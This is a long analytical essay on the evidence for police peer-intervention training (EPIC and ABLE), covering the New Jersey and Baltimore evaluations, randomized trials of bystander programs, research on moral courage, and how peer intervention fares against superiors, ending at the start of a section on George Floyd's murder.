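Nobody has yet shown that EPIC or ABLE reduces force, injuries or complaints. Researchers in Baltimore and New Jersey searched police records for a reduction and found none that they could credit to the training. They could have missed a real one, because a good intervention may not appear in those records.

### What officers say they did

Isaza and colleagues asked New Jersey officers about nine activities in the previous three months, before the ABLE course and in the two follow-up surveys. Officers reported an average of 1.83 activities before training, 1.46 a year later and 1.87 after two years. The drop in the first year was statistically significant, but the difference between the first and last figures was not.

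The researchers defined an intervention as any action to prevent, reduce or stop harm, including a subtle gesture. But the nine activities in their surveys also included taking a slow breath to calm down on duty and telling a partner how best to step in if needed. These were two of the three most common activities in every survey. An officer could report both without having stopped a colleague from doing anything.

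The answers from before the course are more informative. In the previous three months, 30 percent of officers said they had stepped in to prevent a colleague's mistake, and 21 percent said they had done so to protect a colleague's health or wellbeing. Many officers were evidently already intervening before the training. Yet only 15 percent said a colleague had stepped in to prevent one of their own mistakes. Many of the interventions may have involved the same few error-prone officers, or some may have been so tactful that the other officer didn't notice. Officers may also remember correcting someone better than being corrected, in which case the 30 percent is too high.

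Few officers answered the follow-up surveys, and those on patrol, who have the most chances to intervene, were underrepresented. About 10 percent of respondents in the first follow-up and 15 percent in the second said they had applied ABLE strategies in the past 60 days. Even a reliable drop in interventions would be hard to interpret, because officers might have lost the courage to step in or their colleagues might have given them less reason to.

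### Baltimore from 2017 to 2021

Researchers who examined Baltimore's records from 2017 through 2021 found no detectable effect of EPIC on complaints, use of force or referrals. They used a time-series analysis, in which they estimated what would have happened without EPIC from the pattern before it began, then compared the later figures with that estimate. This method works best when the earlier period is normal and nothing else important happens around the time the program starts.

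Baltimore's training came at a very bad time. The pandemic reached the United States in early 2020, and protests over George Floyd's murder began that May. Baltimore's lesson plan opens with Floyd's death, so instructors must have taught that version of the course after the pandemic and the protests had begun.

The lockdowns and the protests could also have pushed the figures in opposite directions. Lockdowns kept people at home and reduced their contact with the police. In New Jersey, force reports fell 41.5 percent from 2019 to 2020, before any officer there took ABLE through the state program, although a change in reporting may explain part of the drop. But protests can lead to more force and complaints, and public anger may have made residents more willing to complain.

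Swings this large would hide an improvement of a few percent. If police activity picked up again as the city reopened, a helpful course could look harmful. The Baltimore result is some evidence against a dramatic improvement, but it can't rule out a modest one.

### Trained and untrained agencies in New Jersey

A much bigger test took place in New Jersey. In the second of their three reports, published in September 2025, Isaza and colleagues evaluated the state's whole reform package, which included ABLE, the ICAT de-escalation course, a stricter policy on force and a standard form for reporting it. The researchers found no consistent reduction in force, injuries or complaints.

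Their broadest analysis covered 519 agencies. They counted a county as trained once 80 percent of its officers had taken the course, and compared each agency's monthly number of force reports before and after that date, using periods of six, nine and 12 months on either side. Because counties finished training at different times, they used agencies still waiting for training as a comparison group.

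| Outcome | Change 6 months after ABLE | Change 9 months after | Change 12 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All force reports | +1% | +4% | +6% |
| Force reports with a Hispanic subject | +15% | +26% (significant) | +24% (significant) |
| Injuries to people subjected to force | +6% | +8% | +14% (significant) |
| Injuries to officers | +2% | +2% | +8% |

None of the changes in total force was statistically significant. Over 12 months, the margin of error ran from a fall of between 4 and 5 percent to a rise of about 17 percent. ABLE is therefore unlikely to have cut total force by much in its first year, though a small reduction is possible.

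Force against Hispanic people increased, while force against Black and white people did not change significantly. A course on stopping colleagues seems unlikely to raise force against only one ethnic group. Isaza and colleagues observed that force reports with Hispanic subjects climbed steadily from 2021 through 2024, with no sudden jump when agencies finished training or the new policy began. That suggests a longer trend with some other cause, which the researchers did not identify. The increase is still a serious finding, because a package meant to reduce force did not prevent it.

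The analysis had trouble separating the effect of training from trends like this one. The researchers adjusted for differences between counties and for the seasons, but apparently not for a general rise in the use of force across the state. They used the same model to estimate the effect of the new force policy, which began everywhere on the same day. Adjusting for all statewide changes over time would have removed the policy's effect too, so the model would have left those changes in both the policy and the training results.

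The table fits this explanation, since most of the estimates grow as the period gets longer, as they would if force and injuries were rising steadily for unrelated reasons. The average "after" month comes half a year later than the average "before" month when the comparison covers six months on either side, and a full year later when it covers 12, so the same trend produces twice the difference.

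The researchers also could not separate the effects of ABLE from those of ICAT, because counties taught the two courses at nearly the same time. An effect of either course would show up in the results for both. The nine-month rise in force against Hispanic people, for example, was 26.4 percent after each course.

### The rise in injuries

Injuries to people subjected to force rose 13.5 percent in the year after ABLE, with no significant change at six or nine months. If the training had made officers hesitate or get in each other's way, one might expect injuries to rise sooner, while the course was fresh in their minds. The state's general upward trend is a simpler explanation, though a delayed effect is possible.

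Isaza and colleagues also compared 2023, the first year the whole package was in place, with 2022. Total force rose by 9.5 percent, injuries to officers by 15.4 percent and injuries to the people they used force on by 21.5 percent. These are the most alarming figures in the evaluation, but they are its weakest evidence about the package's effects because no untrained agencies remained for comparison.

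Police were also busier in 2023. In the 436 agencies with complete records, reports of serious crime rose 7.7 percent and arrests for those crimes rose 15.8 percent. More arrests give officers more occasions to use force. The state's crime and arrest figures were annual, so the researchers could not adjust for them in their monthly comparisons.

From 2021 to 2024, injuries to people subjected to force grew 46 percent, about twice as fast as force reports. The researchers concluded that injuries had risen in step with force because the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, but a difference can be real without reaching significance. Either encounters became more harmful or officers recorded more of the injuries. The new policy required officers to request medical help after any use of force, which may have led them to record more injuries.

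### Twenty-seven agencies with usable histories

A year of earlier data is a short baseline, particularly when that year is 2021, so Isaza and colleagues also used interrupted time series analysis, as researchers did in Baltimore, with records going back to January 2018. The older records were a mix of electronic and handwritten forms, and a computer program had to extract information from about 40,000 of them.

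Only 27 of the 519 agencies, about one in 20, had records good enough to use. Only 448 had any force reports from the earlier years. About 300 of those used force too rarely for the method, which needed at least 42 reports a year to detect a change. Another 119 had counts that were too unstable, and the researchers blamed most of this on the switch to a statewide online form in October 2020. Reports from Trenton's police fell from 1,100 in 2019 to 350 in 2021, before many officers had been through the training.

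At 19 of the 27 agencies, use of force did not change significantly after ABLE. It rose significantly at six and fell significantly at two. With 27 tests, though, one or two agencies would probably show a "significant" change by chance alone. The researchers therefore applied a stricter standard, counting a change as significant only if it would arise by chance less than about 0.18 percent of the time.

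The researchers reported that three agencies passed, but only two clearly met the standard. The third, Lawrence Township, had a probability of 1 percent and should have failed. Use-of-force reports fell by about 58 percent at the Bergen County Sheriff's Office and rose by about 61 percent in West Orange. Neither change should be attributed to ABLE.

Results for the other parts of the package leaned further toward increases in force. After the policy change, force rose significantly at nine agencies and fell at two, before the stricter standard was applied. Once the whole package was in place, it rose at ten and fell at four. The longer history helps, but these analyses had no untrained agencies for comparison, so anything else that changed in a town around the same time, such as a new chief or a rise in crime, could have produced the same result.

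The counts also varied more from month to month than the statistical model assumed, which can make ordinary fluctuations look significant. Overall, the data from the 27 agencies show no sign that ABLE reduced force. These agencies were an unusual group, because an agency qualified only if it used force fairly often and its counts were stable before the reforms.

### Careful teaching and fewer injuries

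The most encouraging result concerns training fidelity, or how closely a county followed the course as designed. Isaza and colleagues interviewed the training's organizers and scored each county from 1 to 3. Counties that taught the full eight hours of ABLE without changes got the top score, and those that taught less than eight hours got the lowest.

They then compared agencies using quantile regression. Ordinary regression describes the average agency, which can mislead when a few big departments account for much of the force. Quantile regression looks separately at agencies a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the ranking from least force to most. The table shows the difference associated with a fidelity score one point higher, using data from 2021 through 2024.

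| Outcome | Agencies with low counts | Agencies in the middle | Agencies with high counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force reports | 11.2 fewer (significant) | 12.2 fewer | 28.1 fewer |
| Injuries to people subjected to force | 2.2 fewer (significant) | 2.7 fewer | 6.0 fewer |
| Injuries to officers | 1.2 fewer (significant) | 1.6 fewer (significant) | 1.5 fewer |

The researchers concluded that fidelity was linked to better outcomes mainly in low-risk agencies, but the data don't show that careful teaching fails in busier ones. The estimates for the busier agencies are generally as large or larger, and they missed significance because they were less precise.

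The results don't show that the training works in quiet areas, either. The model adjusted for poverty, housing turnover and the rates of crime, arrests and force complaints per officer, but not for the number of officers in an agency. The whole course might be easier to teach in a county of small departments, which would have fewer force reports anyway. Only 21 counties had scores, so a few well-organized ones could strongly influence the result.

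Another analysis avoids part of this problem by using the share of force encounters that ended in injury instead of the total number. The researchers sorted 430 agencies by whether their share tended to be above or below the state average from 2021 through 2024. After they adjusted for local conditions, an agency had about 25 percent lower odds of being in the above-average group for each extra point of ABLE fidelity in its county.

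However, the agencies with few injuries after training also had few before it, so the course can't have caused that existing difference. Well-run departments may both injure fewer people and take training seriously, and a department with few violent encounters may have more time to teach the course properly. The researchers say they are not claiming that fidelity to ABLE reduced injuries.

Fidelity to ICAT had no link to force or injuries in any of these analyses, which counts slightly in ABLE's favor. If good management alone explained ABLE's results, one might expect counties that taught ICAT carefully to do better too. But ICAT took 12 hours over two days and may have been harder to deliver as planned, so its fidelity scores may be a weaker measure of how well a county was run.

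### What New Jersey learned from training everyone

New Jersey put nearly all of its officers through ABLE, though it has more than 500 separate police agencies. It postponed the deadline twice, from December 2021 to April 2022 and then to September, partly because of the pandemic. Each county organized its own classes, so the course varied slightly from place to place.

In their third report, Isaza and colleagues found that the state had no dedicated way to make sure agencies updated their policies, trained every officer and submitted their data. They judged compliance with the new policy to be considerable, but could review valid policies from only 168 of 522 agencies. Agencies that had not updated their policies may have been less likely to send them in. The survey of police executives had a similar weakness, with 139 responses from 524 agencies.

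They also interviewed all 24 training coordinators, so their account of how the courses went has a firmer basis. They concluded that statewide reform is feasible but depends on faithful delivery, good teaching, attention to feedback and long-term investment. The advice is sensible and fits the follow-up surveys, in which nearly half of the officers said their supervisors seldom or never reinforced ABLE. But the fidelity results can't establish cause, so nobody knows how much better the outcomes would have been if every county had followed this advice.

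Isaza and colleagues recommend concentrating future programs on the agencies that use the most force and adapting them to local problems. Essex, Hudson and Camden counties accounted for nearly a third of the state's force reports. The researchers found that high-risk agencies were less likely to have received ABLE as designed, so the officers who most needed the training may have received a weaker version of it. Departments that rarely use force still have a reason to train, since a single failure to intervene can be fatal, but the state can't expect their force figures to improve much.

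The state needed over a year to train everyone, so some counties had to go first. It could easily have chosen them at random and left a longer gap before the last counties began. Comparing early and late counties would then have given much better evidence of what the course did. Separating the effects of ABLE from those of ICAT in the same way would have required some counties to teach one course well before the other.

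### Why a success would be hard to see

All of these studies count uses of force, most of which are lawful, while ABLE is meant to prevent the small share that are not. New Jersey's 2023 figures show how much this mismatch matters.

That year, civilians made 789 complaints of improper force. If ABLE had halved that number, and each prevented complaint had also meant one fewer force report, there would have been about 395 fewer reports. That is about 2.3 percent of the 17,064 force reports filed in 2023 by the 436 agencies with complete records. The percentage is nearly the same using the statewide total of 17,517.

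Force reports often change by more than 2.3 percent for other reasons. They fell 10.3 percent from 2018 to 2019, and rose 7 percent from 2021 to 2022 and 9 percent from 2022 to 2023. Changes this large would hide a 2.3 percent change in most years, though not in every year, since reports rose only 1.6 percent from 2023 to 2024. A 2.3 percent change is also well inside the margin of error in the 12-month comparison. ABLE could therefore have halved improper-force complaints without Isaza and colleagues being able to detect it in total force.

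The example is only a rough guide, because the two numbers measure different things. Officers file force reports about their own conduct, usually for force that nobody disputes. A complaint is a civilian's accusation and may concern force that the officer never reported. Many people who suffer improper force never complain, and some complaints are mistaken. The true number of cases of improper force could be well above or below 789.

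An intervention can also succeed without reducing the number of reports. If Diaz pulls her sergeant off a handcuffed man after one punch, she spares the man several more, but the sergeant still has to report using force. If she and Kim then have to use force to control the man, the number of reports may rise, because each officer who uses force files a separate one.

A measure of the severity of force would capture that success. Isaza and colleagues had planned to use one, but the computer program often misread the type of force on the older forms, and the newer reports could list several types in a single answer. They think some of their results may have risen because officers used more low-level force to avoid something worse. That is possible, but the rise in injuries gives some reason to doubt it.

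Changes in how police record force can obscure any effect of training. Houston's police recorded 4,566 uses of force in 2023 and 9,110 in 2024. A real increase of that size in one year would be extraordinary, so the department may well have changed what it counted. Training could also affect the figures, because officers who expect colleagues to speak up may report force they would once have left out.

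Complaints are closer to what ABLE is meant to prevent, and those about improper force fell by 9 percent in New Jersey, from 867 in 2022 to 789 in 2023. But civilian complaints of all kinds fell by about the same percentage that year, so the decline was not specific to force. The drop in force complaints also falls just short of statistical significance, even assuming complaints arrive independently of one another. The state had only three years of complaint data, with just a few months from before training began, so the researchers only described the trend.

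Counting only the complaints that investigators upheld would remove many unfounded accusations, but it would leave very few complaints. Of the 2,504 improper-force complaints that civilians made from 2021 through 2023, agencies upheld 19, or about six a year in a state with 31,000 officers. That number may also depend more on how departments investigate themselves than on how often their officers use improper force.

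### The claims about New Orleans

The best-known claims that peer intervention works come from New Orleans, where excessive force fell during a period of many reforms, EPIC among them.

The timing makes it even harder to credit EPIC. Monitoring under the consent decree began in August 2013, and only a third of the force had taken EPIC by the summer of 2016. Any improvement before the course began must have come from something else. EPIC may have contributed to later improvement, but so may body cameras, which give officers a reason to control their tempers even if no colleague would step in.

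Officers' stories are better evidence that interventions happen than that training causes them. Sergeant Wilson told a deputy from another agency to stop kicking a suspect, and a story like that can teach other officers what to do. But before taking any course, nearly a third of New Jersey's surveyed officers said they had recently prevented a colleague's mistake. We would need to know what Wilson would have done without EPIC training to credit the program with his intervention.

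New Orleans was well placed to test whether the training changed what officers did. In mid-2016, trained and untrained officers were working in the same city under the same policies. Supervisors were looking for interventions in body-camera footage and could have compared how often the two groups stepped in when a colleague began to lose control. The comparison would have needed care, since officers who took the course early may have been the keenest. Neither Aronie and Lopez nor Georgetown offers such a comparison to support the claim that EPIC works.

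The federal court's 2025 finding of "substantial compliance" doesn't show that the training changed what officers do. It covered all the reforms the decree required, and a department can comply by teaching a course that has no effect. New Orleans is good evidence that a troubled department can adopt peer intervention and keep it going for years, which was far from certain when the working group first met. No one knows how much force the program prevented there.

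### Georgetown's randomized trial

Georgetown's own trial has a much stronger design because it randomly assigns groups of officers to take ABLE or serve as controls. With enough groups, the trained and control officers should be fairly similar in experience, leadership and neighborhood. A pandemic or a new state policy would also affect both, so it would be less likely to distort the comparison.

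Assigning officers to the training in groups makes sense because the course is about how colleagues treat one another. If only half of a squad took it, they might teach the agreed code word to the other half, who would no longer be a proper control. But officers in the same group tend to resemble each other, so assigning 1,000 officers in groups provides less information than assigning them individually.

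The trial is still under way, so it can't yet settle the question. Because it relies on surveys, its results may be better evidence of what officers think and say they do than of how they behave. A clear improvement over the control group would still answer the objection that attitudes might have changed without ABLE.

Complaints are so rare that adding them to the trial as an outcome would not be a simple solution. In 2023, New Jersey had about 25 improper-force complaints for every 1,000 officers. At that rate, a one-year trial with 1,000 trained and 1,000 untrained officers would produce about 25 complaints in the untrained group and, if training halved the rate, about 13 in the trained group. Even with an effect that large, the trial would have only about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result.

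A one-fifth reduction would be more plausible for a one-day course but far harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of finding it, researchers would need to follow about 14,000 trained and 14,000 untrained officers for a year, which is nearly every officer in New Jersey. Assigning officers in groups rather than individually would require even more.

Researchers could use a smaller trial if they measured something that happens more often. Isaza and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of body-camera footage for signs of peer intervention and de-escalation. Reviewers who did not know which officers had taken the course could find moments when an officer was losing his temper and record whether a colleague stepped in, how quickly, and whether the officer backed down. They would miss off-camera interventions, but they would count the behavior ABLE teaches, including successful interventions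 that never appear in complaints or force reports.

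## Can moral courage be trained at all?

Aronie and Lopez write that few people could muster the "extraordinary moral courage" to stop a fellow officer without learning how to do it and working in a culture that supports it. This may mean that training makes officers braver, so that they accept risks they used to avoid. Or it may mean that training leaves them as brave as before but makes intervening less risky, so that an officer of ordinary courage can do it.

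The difference would matter if Diaz moved to another department. If the course made her braver, she would still be braver in a place where nobody had heard of ABLE. If she stopped her sergeant because the squad had a code word and he had told everyone to speak up, she would lose most of that support when she moved.

EPIC and ABLE mainly try to make intervening easier and less risky. PACT gives an officer words she would otherwise have to find under stress, a commander's pin signals that she has permission to intervene, and the ban on retaliation should protect her afterwards. The closing pledge and the appeals to loyalty come closest to trying to change an officer's character.

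### How moral courage differs from helping

Psychologists tend to define moral courage by what people do. *Personality processes of everyday moral courage* (Baumert, Mentrup et al., 2023), which draws on earlier work by Osswald, Greitemeyer and others, defines it as acting, at personal risk and with nothing to gain, against someone's violation of a moral principle. This includes confronting the wrongdoer, getting the victim out of reach, calling the authorities or bringing in other bystanders.

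Ordinary helping doesn't require confronting a wrongdoer. In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, nobody had harmed the victim, and nobody would have been angry with a student who fetched help. But an officer who pulls a colleague off a suspect may make an enemy of that colleague. In *Zivilcourage* (German for "civil courage"), Brandstätter, Frey and Schneider also distinguish such acts from helping by their personal risk. Experiments on helping can explain a good deal about why people hesitate, but they leave out the retaliation that officers fear.

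Brandstätter and colleagues also distinguish physical courage, which means risking injury or death, from moral courage, which means defending a conviction at the risk of exclusion. Police officers have plenty of practice with physical danger, but that may not help them much with moral courage, since an officer who will chase an armed man can still dread correcting a sergeant.

### What people say they would do

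*Intervention against others' norm violations under ambiguity* (Baumert, 2020) points out that estimates of how common moral courage is depend heavily on how researchers measure it. The simplest method is to ask people what they would do. A questionnaire described by Ebers and Thomsen in *Methode und Ergebnisse der Evaluation* presents seven situations, including a train compartment where teenagers are telling discriminatory jokes. People rate how much they agree that they would be willing to do something about it, and whether they would expect trouble from the culprits if they did.

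Other researchers put money at stake. In a game described in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, one player gets power by chance. He keeps $9.40 that he could have shared, takes another $11.50 from other players and denies some of them any payout. The participant can send him a message that everyone will see, but she may lose her own payout for doing so. Three other players could also send a message but stay silent. The game recreates an unequal relationship, a personal risk and a group of passive bystanders, though the most anyone can lose is a small sum.

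In a 2023 study by Baumert and colleagues, people in Germany reported on their daily lives for a week. Of the 1,108 who took the personality tests, 678 reported a total of 1,965 occasions when they saw someone break a moral norm. They said they had intervened on 32 percent of those occasions. In an earlier diary study of German students, the figure was just under 15 percent. When researchers stage a theft or an embezzlement, usually only a small fraction of participants do anything noticeable.

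Baumert and colleagues build on an earlier pair of studies about how people respond to a theft. In one, participants read about a theft and said how willing they would be to intervene. In the other, researchers staged a theft and observed what participants did. People who were confident in their abilities, less socially anxious and less prone to making excuses for wrongdoing said they were more willing to intervene, but none of these traits predicted who acted during the staged theft. Only "beneficiary sensitivity" did, which is roughly how much it bothers someone to profit from an injustice done to another person.

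These were separate studies, so they can't show how many people overestimated themselves. But they suggest that imagining an intervention and carrying one out depend on different things. If so, the New Jersey surveys are weaker evidence that training leads officers to intervene, because the clearest gain was in officers' confidence.

In the diary study, by contrast, people who generally believed in their own abilities intervened more, because they felt more able to do something when the moment came. One explanation for the conflict is that a single staged theft is a poor test of personality, while a week of varied incidents gives a general tendency more chances to appear. Another is that confident people are more likely to remember themselves as having stepped in. The diaries can't rule that out, because no independent observer checked the accounts.

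### Are some people simply braver?

Moral courage can be trained to some extent. *Personality Characteristics of Morally Courageous Individuals* (Baumert, Sckopke and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 people in Germany and Austria who had received public awards for moral courage, and another 48 who had nominated themselves, with 323 similar people who reported no such act. The courageous groups were more outgoing, quicker to anger and more attentive to moral questions. They were also less socially anxious, less inclined to avoid risk and less concerned with loyalty and authority.

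This profile is awkward for a police department, which needs officers who follow orders and back each other up. If people who value loyalty are less likely to confront wrongdoing, the instructors' approach of teaching officers that a loyal partner steps in may work better than asking them to value loyalty less.

But the researchers tested these people after their courageous acts. Someone who has confronted an attacker and received an award for it may well become more outgoing and less worried about what others think, so the comparison can't show which traits led to the act and which developed afterward.

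Brandstatter, Jonas and colleagues, in *Self-Regulatory Processes in the Appraisal of Moral Courage Situations*, treat noticing a violation and judging the risk of stepping in as separate judgments that different personality traits may influence. An officer who sees the harm clearly but fears how his colleagues will react needs protection from them, and more ethics lectures will do little for him.

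In the diaries, feeling responsible and feeling able to do something both predicted intervention, even after the researchers accounted for the other judgments. People differ in how readily they feel either, but a situation can produce both within minutes, without changing anyone's character. Baumert and colleagues cite field experiments in which bystanders were more likely to intervene against a theft if researchers had first got them to make a commitment. Staub's confederate had a similar effect when she gave the participant a specific job.

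The evidence favors the less flattering reading of Aronie and Lopez's remark. Traits matter, but researchers have changed what people do by changing the situation, and there is no comparable evidence here that a course makes anyone braver. The commitment experiments also support asking partners to agree on a signal before a shift, because an officer who has agreed to give the signal can't assume that stopping a colleague is somebody else's job.

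### College programs

Promoters of the police courses often point to the campaign against drunk driving. Aronie and Lopez call it highly effective and report that yearly deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell from 21,000 to 12,500 while it ran, from 1983 to 1999. But states also raised the drinking age and toughened their drunk-driving laws during those years, so, as with EPIC in New Orleans, it is hard to tell how much of the change the campaign caused. Programs against sexual assault offer better evidence because researchers have tested them in randomized trials.

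Bystander programs teach students to notice warning signs and step in, and a 2013 federal law requires colleges in federal student-aid programs to offer them to new students. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019) combined 27 studies of high-school and college students, 21 of them randomized. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between trained and untrained students. Positive numbers mean the trained students did better.

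| Outcome, as students reported it | Within about two weeks | 1 to 4 months later | 6 months to a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in intervening | 0.45 (significant) | 0.50 (significant) | 0.13 (one study) |
| Intention to intervene | 0.17 | 0.41 (significant) | 0.23 (significant) |
| Intervening | Not measured | 0.27 (significant) | 0.12 |
| Not committing sexual assault | Not measured | 0.33 (two studies) | 0.10 |

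Trained students reported more interventions than untrained ones for the first few months. The difference was 0.27, or about five points on a 49-point scale used in one of the trials. This was about half as large as the gain in confidence. It was close to the 0.25 shift in New Jersey officers' attitudes, but the behavior people report is harder to change than their attitudes.

After six months the difference was no longer significant. One sentence in the review wrongly calls it significant, contradicting the review's own figures and summary. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department guide to research, also reports no significant difference. But only four studies followed students that long, and the margin of error, −0.08 to 0.32, includes the earlier 0.27. The effect may have faded, or there may have been too few students to detect it.

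A 2018 review by Jouriles and colleagues of 24 studies of college students, summarized by PreventConnect (2020), found a larger effect on intervening (0.39). The effect shrank over time but was still significant after three months. Both reviews are evidence that training changes reported behavior for months, but neither shows that the effect of one session lasts a year.

Kettrey and colleagues found no evidence that the programs reduced sexual assaults by participants. The estimated effect of 0.33 favors the programs, but its margin of error, from −0.70 to 1.36, is too wide for the estimate to be of much use. The researchers suggest that students take these courses as potential allies and don't see themselves as potential offenders. Officers may do the same, in which case a day of ABLE training would do little to restrain an officer with a temper, and its value would depend on his colleagues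 stepping in.

There are two reasons not to apply the favorable result directly to moral courage. First, all the studies relied on students' own reports, and the reviewers saw a high risk of some other bias in about 80 percent of the randomized trials, typically because researchers were evaluating programs they had designed. Second, much of what the trials measured was ordinary helping by the psychologists' definition. For example, students reported walking a drunk friend home from a party, which may prevent an assault but may involve nobody to confront and little to fear.

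### Green Dot in Kentucky's high schools

*RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a program called Green Dot could make whole schools safer. The trial randomly assigned 26 Kentucky high schools, 13 to Green Dot and 13 to carry on as usual. Educators from rape crisis centers gave a 50-minute talk at each Green Dot school every year. From the second year, they also gave about five hours of training to students whom others respected or followed, whether or not those students were good at sports or schoolwork. The training covered the same three Ds that ABLE uses.

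Students filled in anonymous surveys every spring from 2010 to 2014, nearly 90,000 in all. In the third year of the program, 5.3 percent of students in Green Dot schools said they had committed sexual violence in the past 12 months, compared with 6.3 percent in the other schools. In the fourth year, the figures were 5.0 and 6.3 percent. After adjustment for the grouping of students in schools, the rate in Green Dot schools was 17 percent lower in the third year and 21 percent lower in the fourth, and both differences were statistically significant.

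The improvement took time. In the first year, Green Dot schools reported more acts of sexual violence, an average of 300 per school against 211. The talks may have led students to recognize more acts as violence, or the difference may have been due to chance. If the trial had ended then, the program would have appeared harmful.

The later drop was statistically significant only among girls. The result for boys was in the same direction, and the difference between the sexes could easily be due to chance, but the trial does not establish that boys benefited.

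Students also knew which program their school had, and after several years of talks about violence, some may have been less willing to admit committing it. Reports from victims also fell, which is some reassurance because victims have less reason to protect the school's record. In Green Dot schools, 13 percent fewer students reported being victims in the third year and 12 percent fewer in the fourth.

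*Do Violence Acceptance and Bystander Actions Explain the Effects of Green Dot* (Bush, Coker and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed the surveys to find out how the program might have worked. Students in Green Dot schools reported more bystander actions, such as telling someone to stop harassing another person, and were less accepting of violence. Once the researchers adjusted for those two changes, the program was no longer significantly linked to sexual violence.

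This fits the theory behind bystander training but doesn't prove it. All the measurements came from the same anonymous surveys, so a student who wanted to look good could have done so on every question. The fall in acceptance of violence also makes it unclear how much bystanders contributed, since some students may have decided on their own not to do something they would once have excused.

The Green Dot results can be reconciled with the Campbell review (Kettrey and colleagues). Many of the programs in the review were single sessions, and Kettrey and colleagues asked whether participants committed fewer assaults. Coker and colleagues surveyed everyone in schools that repeated Green Dot for years. If training works by changing what a whole group will tolerate, a short trial that follows individual students could miss the effect.

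### Civil-courage courses in Germany

German courses focus more directly on confronting a wrongdoer, but they have the same difficulty producing lasting effects. Netzwerk gegen Gewalt (2012), a violence-prevention network in the state of Hesse, published an evaluation of a school program that includes civil courage. The training had a positive effect at first, but a year later trained pupils no longer differed from a control group. The program also had no demonstrable effect on personality traits related to aggression, though this was not one of its main aims. The evaluators still recommended continuing the program, with added measures to make the effect last.

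Ebers and Thomsen tested a much lighter intervention in a randomized field experiment. People saw one of several versions of material encouraging civil courage, some with game-like elements to draw viewers in. On the train-compartment questionnaire, they then said they were more willing to intervene, and the more intensive versions had larger effects. These are stated intentions, though, and the staged theft is a good reason to distrust them.

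In *Prevention of Aggression in schools through a bystander intervention training*, Pfetsch, Steffgen and colleagues (2011) looked at how often pupils stood by. Teachers delivered the training, and both passive bystanding and victimization fell over time. The effects were stronger in classes with better teaching. This resembles the New Jersey finding on training fidelity and has a similar weakness, because a teacher who delivers a course well may also run a calmer classroom.

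An article from the University of Zurich in Dialog Ethik (2017) argues that civil courage doesn't require heroes. Although its examples include Hans and Sophie Scholl, who died for resisting the Nazis, it argues that civil courage starts small, with looking, listening and stepping in. Police instructors make a similar assumption when they teach officers to step in early, while it still takes little courage.

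### Speaking up in hospitals

Hospitals resemble police departments more closely than schools do, because staff work under a steep hierarchy and depend on one another, and a mistake can kill someone. In a survey cited by Aronie and Lopez, 40 percent of clinicians had kept quiet or stayed passive during patient care to avoid questioning a known intimidator. But Aronie and Lopez don't report whether hospital staff spoke up more after training, or even felt more confident about doing so.

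*Interventions to address unprofessional behaviours between staff in acute care* is a realist review, which looks for the conditions under which an approach works and does not calculate an average effect. It explains that encouraging bystanders to step in can stop bad behavior in the moment and show everyone that it is unacceptable. But in organizations where speaking up is unsafe, it can expose them to reprisals. It can also cause what the reviewers call moral injury, the guilt staff feel when they have learned that they ought to intervene but don't. The reviewers advise encouraging staff to intervene only when they feel safe and confident.

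That advice is hard to apply to a beating, because the victim can't wait until Diaz feels safe. But her chief can take it as a warning that a department that joins ABLE and then tolerates retaliation leaves an officer worse off than if she had never taken the course. She can now expect to be investigated if she doesn't intervene, as well as retaliation if she does.

### What police departments can expect

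Researchers in the college and Kentucky trials did not observe students deciding whether to step in. They have directly observed changes in conduct only in experiments where a bystander had just made a commitment or received a specific task. Those effects appeared within minutes, and the experiments did not follow anyone long enough to show whether the effects lasted. The evidence for courses is that people report intervening more for one to four months.

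Young people who took courses similar to ABLE, some much shorter, said they had stepped in more often, and the program that did best included the three Ds. This makes it more plausible that ABLE changes what officers do, at least for a while and in small ways. If officers responded the same way, they would more often have a quiet word with a colleague or take over from a partner at a traffic stop.

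A single day of training is less likely to change what officers do in the hardest cases. The trials provide little evidence about people who have to keep working with the person they stopped, and a department can't assume that an officer who will tell a tired partner to take a break will also pull a sergeant off a handcuffed man.

The trials also suggest that ABLE's refresher comes too late. Kettrey and colleagues recommend a booster session within six months, but ABLE requires one only once a year. Ten minutes of practice at roll call every few weeks would cost little and might work better than a longer class once a year, though no one has compared the two in a police department.

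Departments could also follow Green Dot in giving extra training to the people others copy, since every squad has officers like that. This would be cheaper than lengthening the course for everyone, and a rookie who saw one of these officers accept a correction would learn that correcting a colleague is acceptable in that squad, which an instructor couldn't show him. The Kentucky trial can't show that the extra training was the part that worked, because every Green Dot school also got the talks for all students.

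## Does peer intervention work against superiors and whole units?

Peer intervention is most likely to work on an officer who has lost his temper and will later be glad that a colleague stopped him. It becomes less likely to work as the person doing harm gains authority or allies, and it will rarely change anything when the order comes from the chief. EPIC and ABLE address only some of these situations.

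| Situation | Example | Did the designers have it in mind? |
|---|---|---|
| A peer's lapse | An officer is about to punch a man who insulted him | Yes, this is the central case |
| A superior's lapse | Diaz's sergeant raises his hand to a man in handcuffs | Yes, both courses apply regardless of rank |
| Abuse that a unit tolerates | Several officers beat a man for running away while others watch | Only in part |
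| A harmful order from the top | Commanders tell officers to make stops without legal grounds | No |

PACT grew out of a method for challenging airline captains, so it was meant to address rank from the start. But a captain flying into a storm wants to land safely as much as his copilot does, and once he understands the copilot's warning, they agree on what to do. The same is usually true of a sergeant who has lost his temper. Aronie told BINJ that EPIC is supposed to prevent "good faith mistakes".

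Officers who beat a man for running away haven't made a good-faith mistake. A colleague can still use peer-intervention techniques on them, but a distraction or a tactful question works only on someone who would welcome an excuse to stop. The other officers, who might have supported her, are taking part or keeping quiet.

When an order is harmful, pulling one officer away may not prevent the harm. If Diaz talks one sergeant out of an illegal stop, the commander can send another. She can refuse the order, report it or take it outside the department, but neither training course aims to teach her how.

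### The murder of George Floyd

On May 25, 2020, Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for about nine and a half minutes while Floyd lay handcuffed and face down on a Minneapolis street. J. Alexander Kueng held Floyd's torso, Thomas Lane held his legs and Tou Thao kept the crowd back.

Chauvin was in practice a superior to Lane and Kueng, although all four officers had the same formal rank. He had 19 years' experience, while they were in their first week as full officers. As Kueng's field training officer, he had also taught Kueng the job and assessed his work.

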